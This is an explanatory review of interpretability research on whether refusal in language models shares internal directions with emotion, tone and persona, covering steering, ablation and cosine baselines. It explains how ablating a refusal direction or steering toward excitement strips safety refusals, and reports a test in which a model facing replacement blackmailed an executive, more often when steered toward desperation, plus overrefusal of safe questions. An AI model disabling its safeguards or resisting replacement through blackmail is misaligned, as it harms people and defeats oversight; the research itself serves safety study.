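# How Refusal Is Entangled with Emotion, Tone and Persona in Language Models

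## What do refusal, emotional valence and entanglement mean inside a language model?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chat model is a large language model that a developer has trained further to act as an assistant. This further training, called post-training, includes teaching the model to refuse some requests. For example, it might answer a request for a phishing email with some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Researchers have found numerical signals inside these models that drive such refusals. Other work, mostly separate, has found signals that track emotion, politeness and the character the model is playing.

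The two families of signals may overlap, because a refusal is typically apologetic, deals with an unpleasant subject and is written in the voice of a cautious assistant. If refusal shares machinery with gloom, anger or an apologetic tone, then changing a model's mood could change its safety, and an engineer who only wanted a more cheerful assistant might get a more compliant one. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found an axis from calm to excited inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and pushed the model along it while it answered harmful requests. A push toward excitement cut refusals from 86.5% to 59.5%, and an equal push toward calm raised them to 93.5%. Pushes in random directions changed the rate by no more than two or three points. "Mood" here means a pattern of numbers inside the model, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that the model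 feels anything.

### Directions in activation space

While a model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for every token. The list at one layer and one token is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. Every layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each possible next token.

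A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Much of this research rests on the bet that a property such as sentiment or truth varies along a straight line in that space, a direction. The simplest way to find one is the difference in means. A researcher takes a set of texts A that has the property and a set B that lacks it, records the activation h for each text at the same layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

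v = (average of h over A) − (average of h over B)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to obtain the refusal direction. Removing this direction stops a model refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse. Sun and colleagues used the same method to compare passages labelled "anger", "joy" and so on with neutral passages, obtaining an emotion vector for each label. A persona vector comes from comparing instructions to display a trait with instructions to display its opposite. The subtraction always picks up every average difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. If the harmful instructions happen to be ruder than the harmless ones, v will also encode rudeness.

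Two other tools, probes and sparse autoencoders, find directions through training. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of emotional requests, uses probes to find the layer and direction where refusal shows most clearly, then selects the autoencoder features that align with that direction.

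To learn whether a direction does anything, researchers change it while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along v. With u as v rescaled to length one,

h′ = h − (h · u) u

The product h · u measures how far the activation extends along v. The subtraction makes this product zero and leaves the components at right angles to v unchanged. Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer but ablate at every layer and token, so that later layers cannot reintroduce the direction.

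Strong enough steering makes a model's output incoherent. At the highest strength Sun and colleagues report for Llama, between 29% and 71% of the outputs under arousal steering were abnormal. Because incoherent text is not a refusal, a falling refusal rate can mean that the model has become more compliant or only that it is producing more incoherent text.

### Counting refusals, wanted and unwanted

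The easiest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", as Arditi and colleagues do, but this method is crude. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared several automatic judges of harmful answers with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. A phrase-matching judge agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while a large language model with suitable instructions agreed 90.7% of the time. Careful studies therefore also report a second score for whether the answer was harmful.

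That score is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) use a classifier to judge which attempts succeed, across 510 harmful behaviours ranging from cybercrime to harassment. They found that the length at which a researcher cuts off the model's answers can shift the rate by up to 30%, enough to make figures from different papers incomparable, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours and pairs each with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that misused donations.

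Refusing the second kind of request is overrefusal. The standard example comes from *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), who asked Meta's Llama 2 "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and received a lecture on illegal drugs. XSTest contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones by a few words. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to lexical overfitting, meaning the model reacts to particular words more than to the request.

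Within a year newer models could answer nearly all of XSTest. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder replacement, for which one model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones and three others checked the results. It has 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that agree to everything. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, so the models differed mostly in how readily they refuse overall. If a steering experiment reports results for only harmful requests, or only harmless ones, researchers can easily mistake a shift in that general readiness for a change in how well the model tells the two apart.

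### Valence and arousal

The vocabulary for emotion comes from psychology. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) asked 36 students to sort 28 emotion words into eight categories and arrange the categories in a circle, with opposites facing each other. The words fell around a circle with two axes, a horizontal one from displeasure to pleasure and a vertical one from sleepiness to arousal. "Happy" is almost pure pleasure, at about 8 degrees from the pleasure end of the horizontal axis, while "excited" is at 49 degrees and "astonished" at 70. "Angry" is in the upper left, "gloomy" in the lower left and "calm" in the lower right. A later paper on the model, *There is no happiness in positive affect*, calls the axes valence, from good to bad, and arousal, from alert to sleepy.

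Russell's sorting task measured how people understand emotion words, not what they were feeling at the time. A text predictor could plausibly learn that kind of structure. Sun and colleagues score valence and arousal separately from −1 to +1, where −1 means extremely unpleasant for valence and very calm for arousal. The separation matters because anger and gloom are both unpleasant but lie at opposite ends of the arousal axis. An experiment that pools them as "negative emotion" could miss opposite effects that cancel out.

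### Three claims under one word

When researchers call refusal and emotion entangled, they may mean that their directions inside the model overlap, that changing one changes the other, or only that the two appear together in the texts. These claims need different evidence, and none implies another.

Geometric entanglement is overlap between directions. It is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. A cosine is hard to interpret without a floor, the value that unrelated directions would reach, and a ceiling, the value that two measurements of the same thing would reach. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which studies emotion in a speech model, provides a ceiling by building each direction twice, once from each half of a group of ten speakers. The two anger directions had a cosine of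 0.65, and anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. The overlap between anger and surprise was therefore close to the ceiling, even though 0.60 is well below 1.

Causal entanglement means that changing the representation of one property changes the behaviour tied to another. Establishing it requires an intervention, a control intervention of comparable strength, and a check that the output still makes sense. The effect can be one-way. For example, changing the representation of excitement could weaken refusal even if changing the representation of refusal doesn't affect excitement. The two representations also don't have to overlap. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) shows that two directions at right angles can still affect each other under intervention, because later layers mix them nonlinearly. It proposes a stricter standard,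 representational independence, under which ablating one direction must leave the model's use of the other unchanged across layers.

The apparent link between refusal and emotional valence may be a confound. Harmful requests tend to concern unpleasant things, so the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests will include some valence even if the model's refusals never depend on it. Such confounds can be large. In the speech model, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions came from the speakers' shared voices. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares chat models with the base models they came from and reports that differences in chat formatting distort the estimated number of dimensions in the change by a factor of two to four. Matching the formatting corrects that estimate, but to recover the refusal direction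 researchers must also subtract the shift that appears on control prompts. Another remedy is to use prompts that break the correlation. JailbreakBench pairs harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. *Value Entanglement* (2026) adds pleasant clauses to immoral scenarios and unpleasant clauses to moral ones, and the same method would work with cheerfully worded harmful requests.

The correlation between refusal and negative emotion could come from the researcher's prompts or from the model's training data. If it comes only from prompts in which the harmful requests are also gloomy, the overlap is an artefact and disappears with better prompts. But if nearly every refusal in the training data was also an apology, the model may have learned one mechanism for refusing and apologizing. That overlap would be real even though it came from the training data, and steering should reveal it.

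### What a cosine of −0.18 amounts to

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a cosine of −0.18 between the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B and a persona vector for compliance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) explains what to expect by chance: the cosine between two random directions is centred on zero, and more than 99.7% of pairs fall within three standard deviations. In d dimensions the standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for the model's 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of −0.18 is therefore more than eleven standard deviations from zero.

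The overlap is still small. The square of −0.18 is 0.032, so the two directions share about 3% of their squared length, and the angle between them is about 100 degrees, close to a right angle. Steering 10 units along the compliance direction moves the activation by 10 × (−0.18) = −1.8 along the refusal direction. The rest of the push, 9.8 units long, is at right angles to refusal. Whether −1.8 is a lot depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests normally sit along the refusal direction, which the cosine doesn't measure.

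The effect on behaviour was far larger than 3%. Adding the compliance vector cut refusals of 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the new answers were degenerate and only 42% counted as real compliance. Zhong and Li argue that such a small cosine rules out the simplest explanation, that the compliance vector just cancels the refusal signal. The cosine alone seems too weak to support that conclusion, since adding enough of a vector can cancel a signal it only slightly overlaps with. The example does show that the cosine and the change in refusals can't be predicted from each other.

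### Why random directions are too easy a baseline

The calculation behind those eleven standard deviations assumes that unrelated directions are equally likely to point anywhere, but real activations are not spread evenly through their space. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traced most of the cosine similarity between tokens in several language models to a few "rogue" dimensions. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found the unevenness substantial in GPT-J but much milder in Llama 2. In an extreme case, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 between randomly chosen activations in a model that handles both text and images.

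A difference in means cancels any offset that all activations share, but not their uneven spread. If activations vary mostly along a few directions, the difference between almost any two sets of texts will tend to point largely along those directions, and two unrelated properties will seem to overlap. If λ is the variance along each independent axis of the activations, the typical squared cosine between two directions drawn from the same distribution is roughly Σλ²/(Σλ)². When all the variances are equal, this is 1/d, the same as for random directions in d dimensions. For illustration, if ten of the 4,096 axes held half of the variance, the typical cosine would rise from 0.016 to about 0.16, and a cosine of −0.18 would be barely more than one standard deviation from zero.

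Measurements on a real model support this. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared random directions with a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The vector's cosine similarity with the random directions had a standard deviation of 0.014 when they were drawn from the whole space, and 0.338 when they were drawn from the eight axes along which activations vary most.

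A covariance-matched null includes the unevenness in the baseline. The researcher computes the mean and covariance of real activations, draws artificial activations from a bell-curve distribution with the same mean and covariance, and measures how large a cosine the differences between these draws produce. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses such differences instead of plain random directions. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) explains that the method preserves the covariance and makes every coordinate follow a bell curve, so an overlap that exceeds this null must reflect something more than the shape of the cloud of activations. Zhong and Li compared their −0.18 only with a plain random direction, so it is uncertain whether that figure counts as geometric evidence.

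A baseline can also be too strict. If valence accounts for much of the variation in a model's activations, a baseline that preserves the main axes of variation will reproduce some of the overlap it was meant to test. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with their control vectors, which they made by taking the pairs of examples behind their real vector, randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference, and averaging. A quarter of these control vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Only four of 320 changed the model's behaviour more than the real vector did, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it.

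The choice of baseline also affects causal claims. Luo and colleagues adjusted every push so that it disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vector had an effect of 4.23 on their scale. The effect was below 2.35 for 95% of plain random directions, and below 3.84 for 95% of random directions within the eight strongest axes. If an experimenter steers with an emotion vector and uses only plain random directions as a control, they can rule out that any push of that size would have changed the refusal rate, but any push along an axis the model uses heavily might still have changed it.

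## How does a model represent refusal, and is recognising harm a separate step?

The refusal direction is named for its effect on behaviour, but that effect doesn't establish what the direction represents. It could represent a decision to decline, a judgement that the request is dangerous, or just a tendency to write "I'm sorry". An overlap with emotion would mean something different in each case.

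### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A chat model receives each request inside a template, a fixed string of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The researchers read activations at the markers after the request, when the model has processed all of it and is about to answer.

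Arditi and colleagues took a difference in means at each of these markers and each layer, which gave them many candidate directions. They tested these on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions that they had kept out of the averages. They chose the candidate that best stopped refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's harmful requests. Removing the chosen direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it might be dangerous. On HarmBench, removing the direction raised the attack success rate of Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. With the direction removed, the rate for Llama 2 7B was 79.9% without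 its system prompt but only 22.6% with it, which suggests that something besides this direction can also prevent harmful answers.

Removing the direction hardly changed scores on tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse. Their preliminary trials also suggested that a model keeps its usual chat personality without the direction. That counts against the idea that refusal and persona are the same thing, but changing the persona could still alter refusal.

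### What else the direction picks up

The harmful instructions came from benchmarks for attacking models, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two sets differ in topic, since the harmful one is full of weapons, fraud and abuse. They also differ in sentiment and probably in tone, so the direction may encode all three.

Choosing the candidate that works best doesn't remove the extra material. For illustration, suppose the chosen vector is

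v = 3r + s

where r is a direction of length one that drives refusal, and s is a direction of length one, at right angles to r, that encodes unpleasantness. The vector v passes every behavioural test because it contains r. But its cosine similarity with s is 1/√10, or about 0.32. A researcher who compared v with a valence direction would find a clear overlap even though the part that drives refusal has none. Arditi and colleagues accept that the meaning of their direction is unclear and that it could represent "harm" or "danger".

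There is evidence that real refusal vectors contain more than is needed to control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues replaced the averaging with an optimization that adjusts a vector until it controls refusal, with a penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts. Ablating the resulting directions reduced TruthfulQA accuracy by about 40% less than ablating a difference in means. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 with the difference in means but only to 51.4 with the optimized direction. So at least some of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw when removing refusal was avoidable. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that they could set up to 85–96% of the entries in a refusal vector to zero and keep most of its effect. Neither result shows what the unneeded part of the vector represents. It might include valence, but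 it might equally be topic or writing style.

A more direct check is to choose prompts that separate harm from refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The usual comparison, between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, changes both properties at once. Comparing refused and answered harmless prompts changes only refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions from these two comparisons had a cosine of only about 0.10. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because repeated estimates of the harmless-only direction had a cosine of 0.77 with one another. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, rather than a generic refusal axis.

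The result depends on which harmless refusals are compared. When Joad and colleagues used 23 refused prompts from XSTest, whose safe questions contain dangerous-sounding words, the cosine similarity with the usual refusal direction rose to about 0.53. Perhaps a question about killing a Python process activates some of the same mechanisms as a real threat, while other harmless requests are refused for unrelated reasons.

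### Harm at the end of the instruction, refusal after it

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave an early sign that models register harm separately from refusing. Harmfulness could be read from a model's activations with over 90% accuracy even when a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusal training, had made the model comply. Arditi and colleagues studied one jailbreak in Qwen 1.8B, a string of text appended to harmful requests. It lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The two findings are compatible if harm and refusal are separate signals and a jailbreak weakens only the refusal signal.

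In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. They had noticed that chat models refuse far less often when the template markers after the instruction are missing, even though the request is the same. This suggested that refusal forms at those markers, so they compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

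Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so mistakes help show whether they represent harm and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues studied two kinds of mistake, harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They grouped the refused harmful requests into one cluster and the answered harmless requests into another, then checked which cluster each mistake was closer to. At the last token of the instruction, the mistakes were closer to the cluster with the same harmfulness, but at the last token of the prompt, they were closer to the cluster that got the same response. Among the nearby positions the team examined, the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake were grouped by harmfulness in every model.

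Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own analysis, that activations at the end of the prompt might also track harmfulness and the model might simply misjudge these cases. Clustering can't rule this out, because a harmful request misjudged as harmless would land in the harmless cluster and get an answer.

Readings at the last instruction token can also reflect the token itself. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at that position in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the token that ended the instruction explained where prompts fell along the direction. If harmful examples tend to end in a word and harmless ones in a full stop, for example, the difference in means will partly separate words from full stops. The harm direction also contained other information, because after an adjustment for the final token, its readings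 still agreed between identically trained models with a correlation of 0.74, about the same as for the refusal direction. But an unadjusted reading at this position is weak evidence that a model has recognized harm.

### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Steering is a better test, but refusal rates alone can't separate the two directions, because adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. The low cosine similarity that Zhao and colleagues report between the directions, about 0.1 in Llama 2, doesn't show that they affect the model differently either. The team therefore designed a "reply inversion" task, which reverses the usual link between harm and a negative reply. The prompt states what a user wants and asks whether this could cause harm, and the model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.

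| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Answer after changing the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm for both the cake and the bomb, which would be surprising if the direction encoded only the punctuation at the end of an instruction. The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction, because the model already answered "No" about the cake, and the same answer after steering could mean that steering had no effect. For the bomb, steering along the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", the opposite of what a stronger impression of harm would do. The refusal direction seems to favour a negative reply whatever the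 question.

A reader of the online write-up pointed out that answering "No" isn't refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by triggering the words a model uses to refuse, and left open whether models represent the idea of declining. If the direction mostly triggers those words, it could overlap with an apologetic tone simply because refusals contain apologies.

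Other results support the idea that models represent harm separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal representation of harm. They also used this representation to build a detector, which in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for features that drive refusal in two chat models. According to Joad and colleagues, the study found separate sets of features for harm and refusal.

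However, Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal stayed strong under only some jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to link the harm and refusal directions more closely, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model begins to answer.

Some of the harm signal may form before refusal training. An exploratory post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, extracted harmfulness directions from successive training stages of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Directions from late pretraining steered the finished chat model modestly, and those from post-training steered it much more. A model could therefore learn some association between harm and unpleasantness from ordinary text.

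### Many directions that act alike

Wollschläger and colleagues dispute the claim that refusal has a single direction. They searched for a whole region of directions that control it, which they call a concept cone. They look for N directions b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero

also controls refusal. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would push against refusal. Across models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five dimensions, although directions sampled from the larger cones worked less reliably.

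Wollschläger and colleagues also found several refusal directions that meet their stricter standard of representational independence. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions let more harmful requests through, and removing four or more was more effective than removing the difference-in-means direction. This is fairly good evidence that refusal depends on several partly separate mechanisms. But an optimizer can find a direction that controls refusal even if the model rarely uses it. They partly answer this objection by showing that attack text in the prompt can suppress one of their directions. They also acknowledge that they trained every direction on the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

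Joad and colleagues compared different reasons for refusing. Their 11 categories include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person, such as "Why did you hit me?" In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Repeated samples from one category gave at least 0.95, so sampling variation alone doesn't explain the differences between categories. Refusals on safety or policy grounds formed one group, and refusals of unclear or impossible requests formed another.

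The remaining overlap is harder to interpret because most of the 11 directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If two groups of refused prompts and the harmless pool were all equally far apart, the directions from the harmless pool to the two refused groups would meet at 60 degrees, as in an equilateral triangle. Their cosine would be 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal had no special connection. A cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

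Joad and colleagues also checked whether topic could explain the differences between categories. They sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that each of the 11 categories covered many of them, always including politics and law. In a second test, they rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal, then rebuilt the direction from the rewritten prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts did not have this effect. These checks make topic an unlikely explanation for the differences between kinds of refusal, but they don't address sentiment, tone, or the basic contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

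Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made Gemma refuse roughly 90% or more of both harmful and harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, but when refusal rates are this close to 100%, almost any effective directions would look alike. At about a third of that strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction, so the claim of near-identical effects holds best when the directions are added strongly.

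The directions also affected how the model refused. With the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its limits as an AI in every refusal. With the direction from incomplete requests, it called the request unclear in 76% of refusals, even though the test prompts were harmful ones that it normally refuses. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the first direction most often produced ordinary safety refusals, so this control over style doesn't fully transfer to other models.

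Removing directions gave very different results from adding them. In Gemma, ablating the direction for any single category stopped at most 14.1% of refusals, while ablating one built from a mixture of categories stopped up to 81.1%. An emotion vector that causes refusals when added might therefore have little to do with how the model normally refuses. An ablation that changes nothing can also mislead, because other features may become active in response. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, a study of two small models, found what Joad and colleagues describe as "hydra" features, which stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones.

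To explain the pattern, Joad and colleagues propose that refusals share a core set of features and differ in more specialized ones. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how much more often each was active for refused harmful prompts than for answered harmless ones. In a middle layer of Gemma, 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. Others belonged to only a few categories and matched particular styles, such as legal disclaimers or short replies saying that the request made no sense. If so, adding any refusal direction would activate the core, and the specialized features would shape the wording.

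Cheng and colleagues offer another reason why different directions can have similar effects. They built refusal vectors by three methods, whose cosine similarities ranged from 0.10 to 0.42, and traced which connections in the later layers carried their effects. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. The sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%, and each set also worked well for the other vectors. An emotion vector with a small cosine similarity to the refusal direction could, in principle, use the same connections.

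### Content features upstream of refusal

These experiments mostly concern the refusal signal after it has formed. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, asked how a model produces that signal. They start from a rough picture in which early and middle layers detect what the request is about, middle layers aggregate the result along the refusal direction and spread it across tokens, and later layers express it as refusal text.

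To study detection, they used Gemma 2 2B and measured how far the activation h₁₅, at layer 15 and the last token of the prompt, extends along the refusal direction r. They then calculated how small changes to the activations h₅ at layer 5 would alter that amount:

m = h₁₅ · r

g = ∂m/∂h₅

For each sparse autoencoder feature at layer 5, with direction d, the product g · d estimates how much the refusal signal would rise or fall if the feature were strengthened. Lee, Breck and Arditi added up these scores over the prompt's tokens, then steered with the highest-scoring features to see whether the model refused.

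Lee, Breck and Arditi wrote three requests that the model answered but that seemed borderline. One asked for a strategy for hugging a person. The highest-scoring feature for this request responds to sexual content, and adding it made the model refuse to write sexually explicit material. Another asked about testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and adding an infectious disease feature made the model refuse and mention a dangerous pathogen. The third asked about getting a client to pay, and adding a scam feature made the model refuse to help with scams. The researchers changed activations only while the model processed the prompt, so the features altered how the model represented the request and didn't directly steer the words of the answer.

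Some features, however, are weak evidence that valence affects harm detection, with friendly content lowering the refusal signal and negative content raising it. For the hugging request, the features that would most reduce the signal included social gestures, farewells and greetings. For the payment request, the feature with the highest score responds to negative descriptions of failures and problems, and the word it most promotes is "dangerous". But a greeting also makes it more likely that a hug is innocent, so these features may carry information about harm and have no separate emotional effect.

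The evidence comes from one small model and three handmade prompts, and the choice of layer 5 was arbitrary. A commenter on the post also warned that a model may decide to refuse first and write a justification afterwards, so the reasons it gives are weak evidence of what caused the refusal. The gradients and the steering results are stronger evidence than the matching explanations.

The three-stage picture fits the findings of Zhao and colleagues, although they separated harm from refusal by token, while Lee, Breck and Arditi separated the stages mainly by layer. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more across kinds of risk than refusal directions do, as one would expect if many specialized detectors feed a common refusal signal.

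### Where emotion or persona could enter

Emotion or persona could affect any of the three stages. Sun and colleagues found that pushing a model toward excitement makes it answer more harmful requests. If excitement does this by affecting detection, the model's harm reading should fall, and the model should be less likely to answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request could cause harm. The effect should also depend on the request. A friendly frame might change how a model registers a question about hugging but have little effect on how it registers one about bombs. A general sense of good and bad would also most naturally contribute at the detection stage.

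A push that acts on aggregation would weaken the refusal direction without changing the model's reading of harm. The model would still say that a bomb could cause harm while giving instructions for making one. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests should fall together, because only the model's general readiness to refuse has changed. The proposal that persona gates refusal fits this case if the persona controls how much the harm signal counts.

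If the push acts at the expression stage, the text could change while both internal readings stay the same. A cheerful model might drop the apology but still withhold the instructions, so a count of stock phrases would show fewer refusals even though harmful answers had not increased. The push could also have a larger effect if starting with an upbeat phrase instead of "I'm sorry" leads the model to continue with a helpful answer.

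To help separate these cases, a researcher could add an emotion vector and then, at each later layer, reset the activation's component along the refusal direction to its original value. If the refusal rate returns to its earlier level, the emotion vector was acting through the refusal direction, and the researcher can use the harm reading to tell whether the change began at detection or aggregation. If the rate doesn't return, the vector was acting later or through one of the other directions that control refusal. The vector could also act at several stages, because a vector added in an early layer stays in the residual stream and can affect every stage after it.

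## How does a model represent emotion, and which emotions are active when it refuses?

Emotion can act at any of these stages only if the model represents it in a form that later layers can use. Research on this began with sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that sentiment varies along a single direction in a model's activations, and that changing the activations along this direction changes what the model writes. These activations also depend on context, such as negation.

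Later work confirmed the direction but found that it misses most of the difference between any two individual texts. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. In one event, a restaurant changes a reservation time and either tells its customers clearly or leaves them waiting. For each pair of texts, the researchers subtracted the activation for the bad outcome from that for the good one. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference on new events had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the direction from the training events. But for a single pair, that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

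Some of the remainder presumably comes from the particular event, but part of it varies with tone and audience. Du and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from the components for tone and steered Llama with what was left. The steered text matched the intended tone better in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% of outputs kept the requested sentiment. Tone and sentiment are therefore partly separable inside the model. Refusals tend to be formal and restrained as well as negative, so a sentiment direction taken from text whose tone wasn't controlled could overlap with refusal through tone alone.

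### Building 171 emotion vectors

Classifying emotions only as positive or negative is too coarse for many questions about refusal, since an angry refusal and a sad one are both negative. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where the team works. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour's fence or a rejected manuscript. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and physical sensations. This makes it less likely that the vectors only detect particular words.

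Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average across all 171 emotions. Sun and colleagues subtracted neutral text instead. The choice of baseline affects the cosines between emotion vectors. If all the emotions and the neutral text were equally far apart, vectors measured from the neutral text would have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, like refusal directions that share a pool of harmless prompts. Vectors measured from the average of the 171 emotions would have a cosine of −1/170, or almost zero, so the shared baseline can't explain the high similarity Sofroniew and colleagues report between sadness and grief, or the negative cosine between joy and sadness.

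The team then removed variation unrelated to emotion. They found the main axes that account for half of the variance in activations from a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, and subtracted each vector's component along those axes. This also makes the cosines easier to trust, though the main findings held without this step.

Sofroniew and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. The first axis accounted for 26% of the variance among the emotion vectors and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene, reflective emotions from intense ones. Across 45 of the emotions, which people had rated in an earlier study, the first axis correlated with valence ratings at r = 0.81 and the second with arousal ratings at r = 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising,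 since even a simple analysis of the emotion words might produce a similar pattern.

These two axes leave 59% of the variance unexplained, and some of that remainder affects behaviour. In one test, an earlier snapshot of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had a chance to blackmail the executive responsible. It did so 22% of the time without steering and 72% when steered toward "desperate". Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" each reduced blackmail, which a single scale from bad to good can't explain.

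### Whose emotion a vector measures

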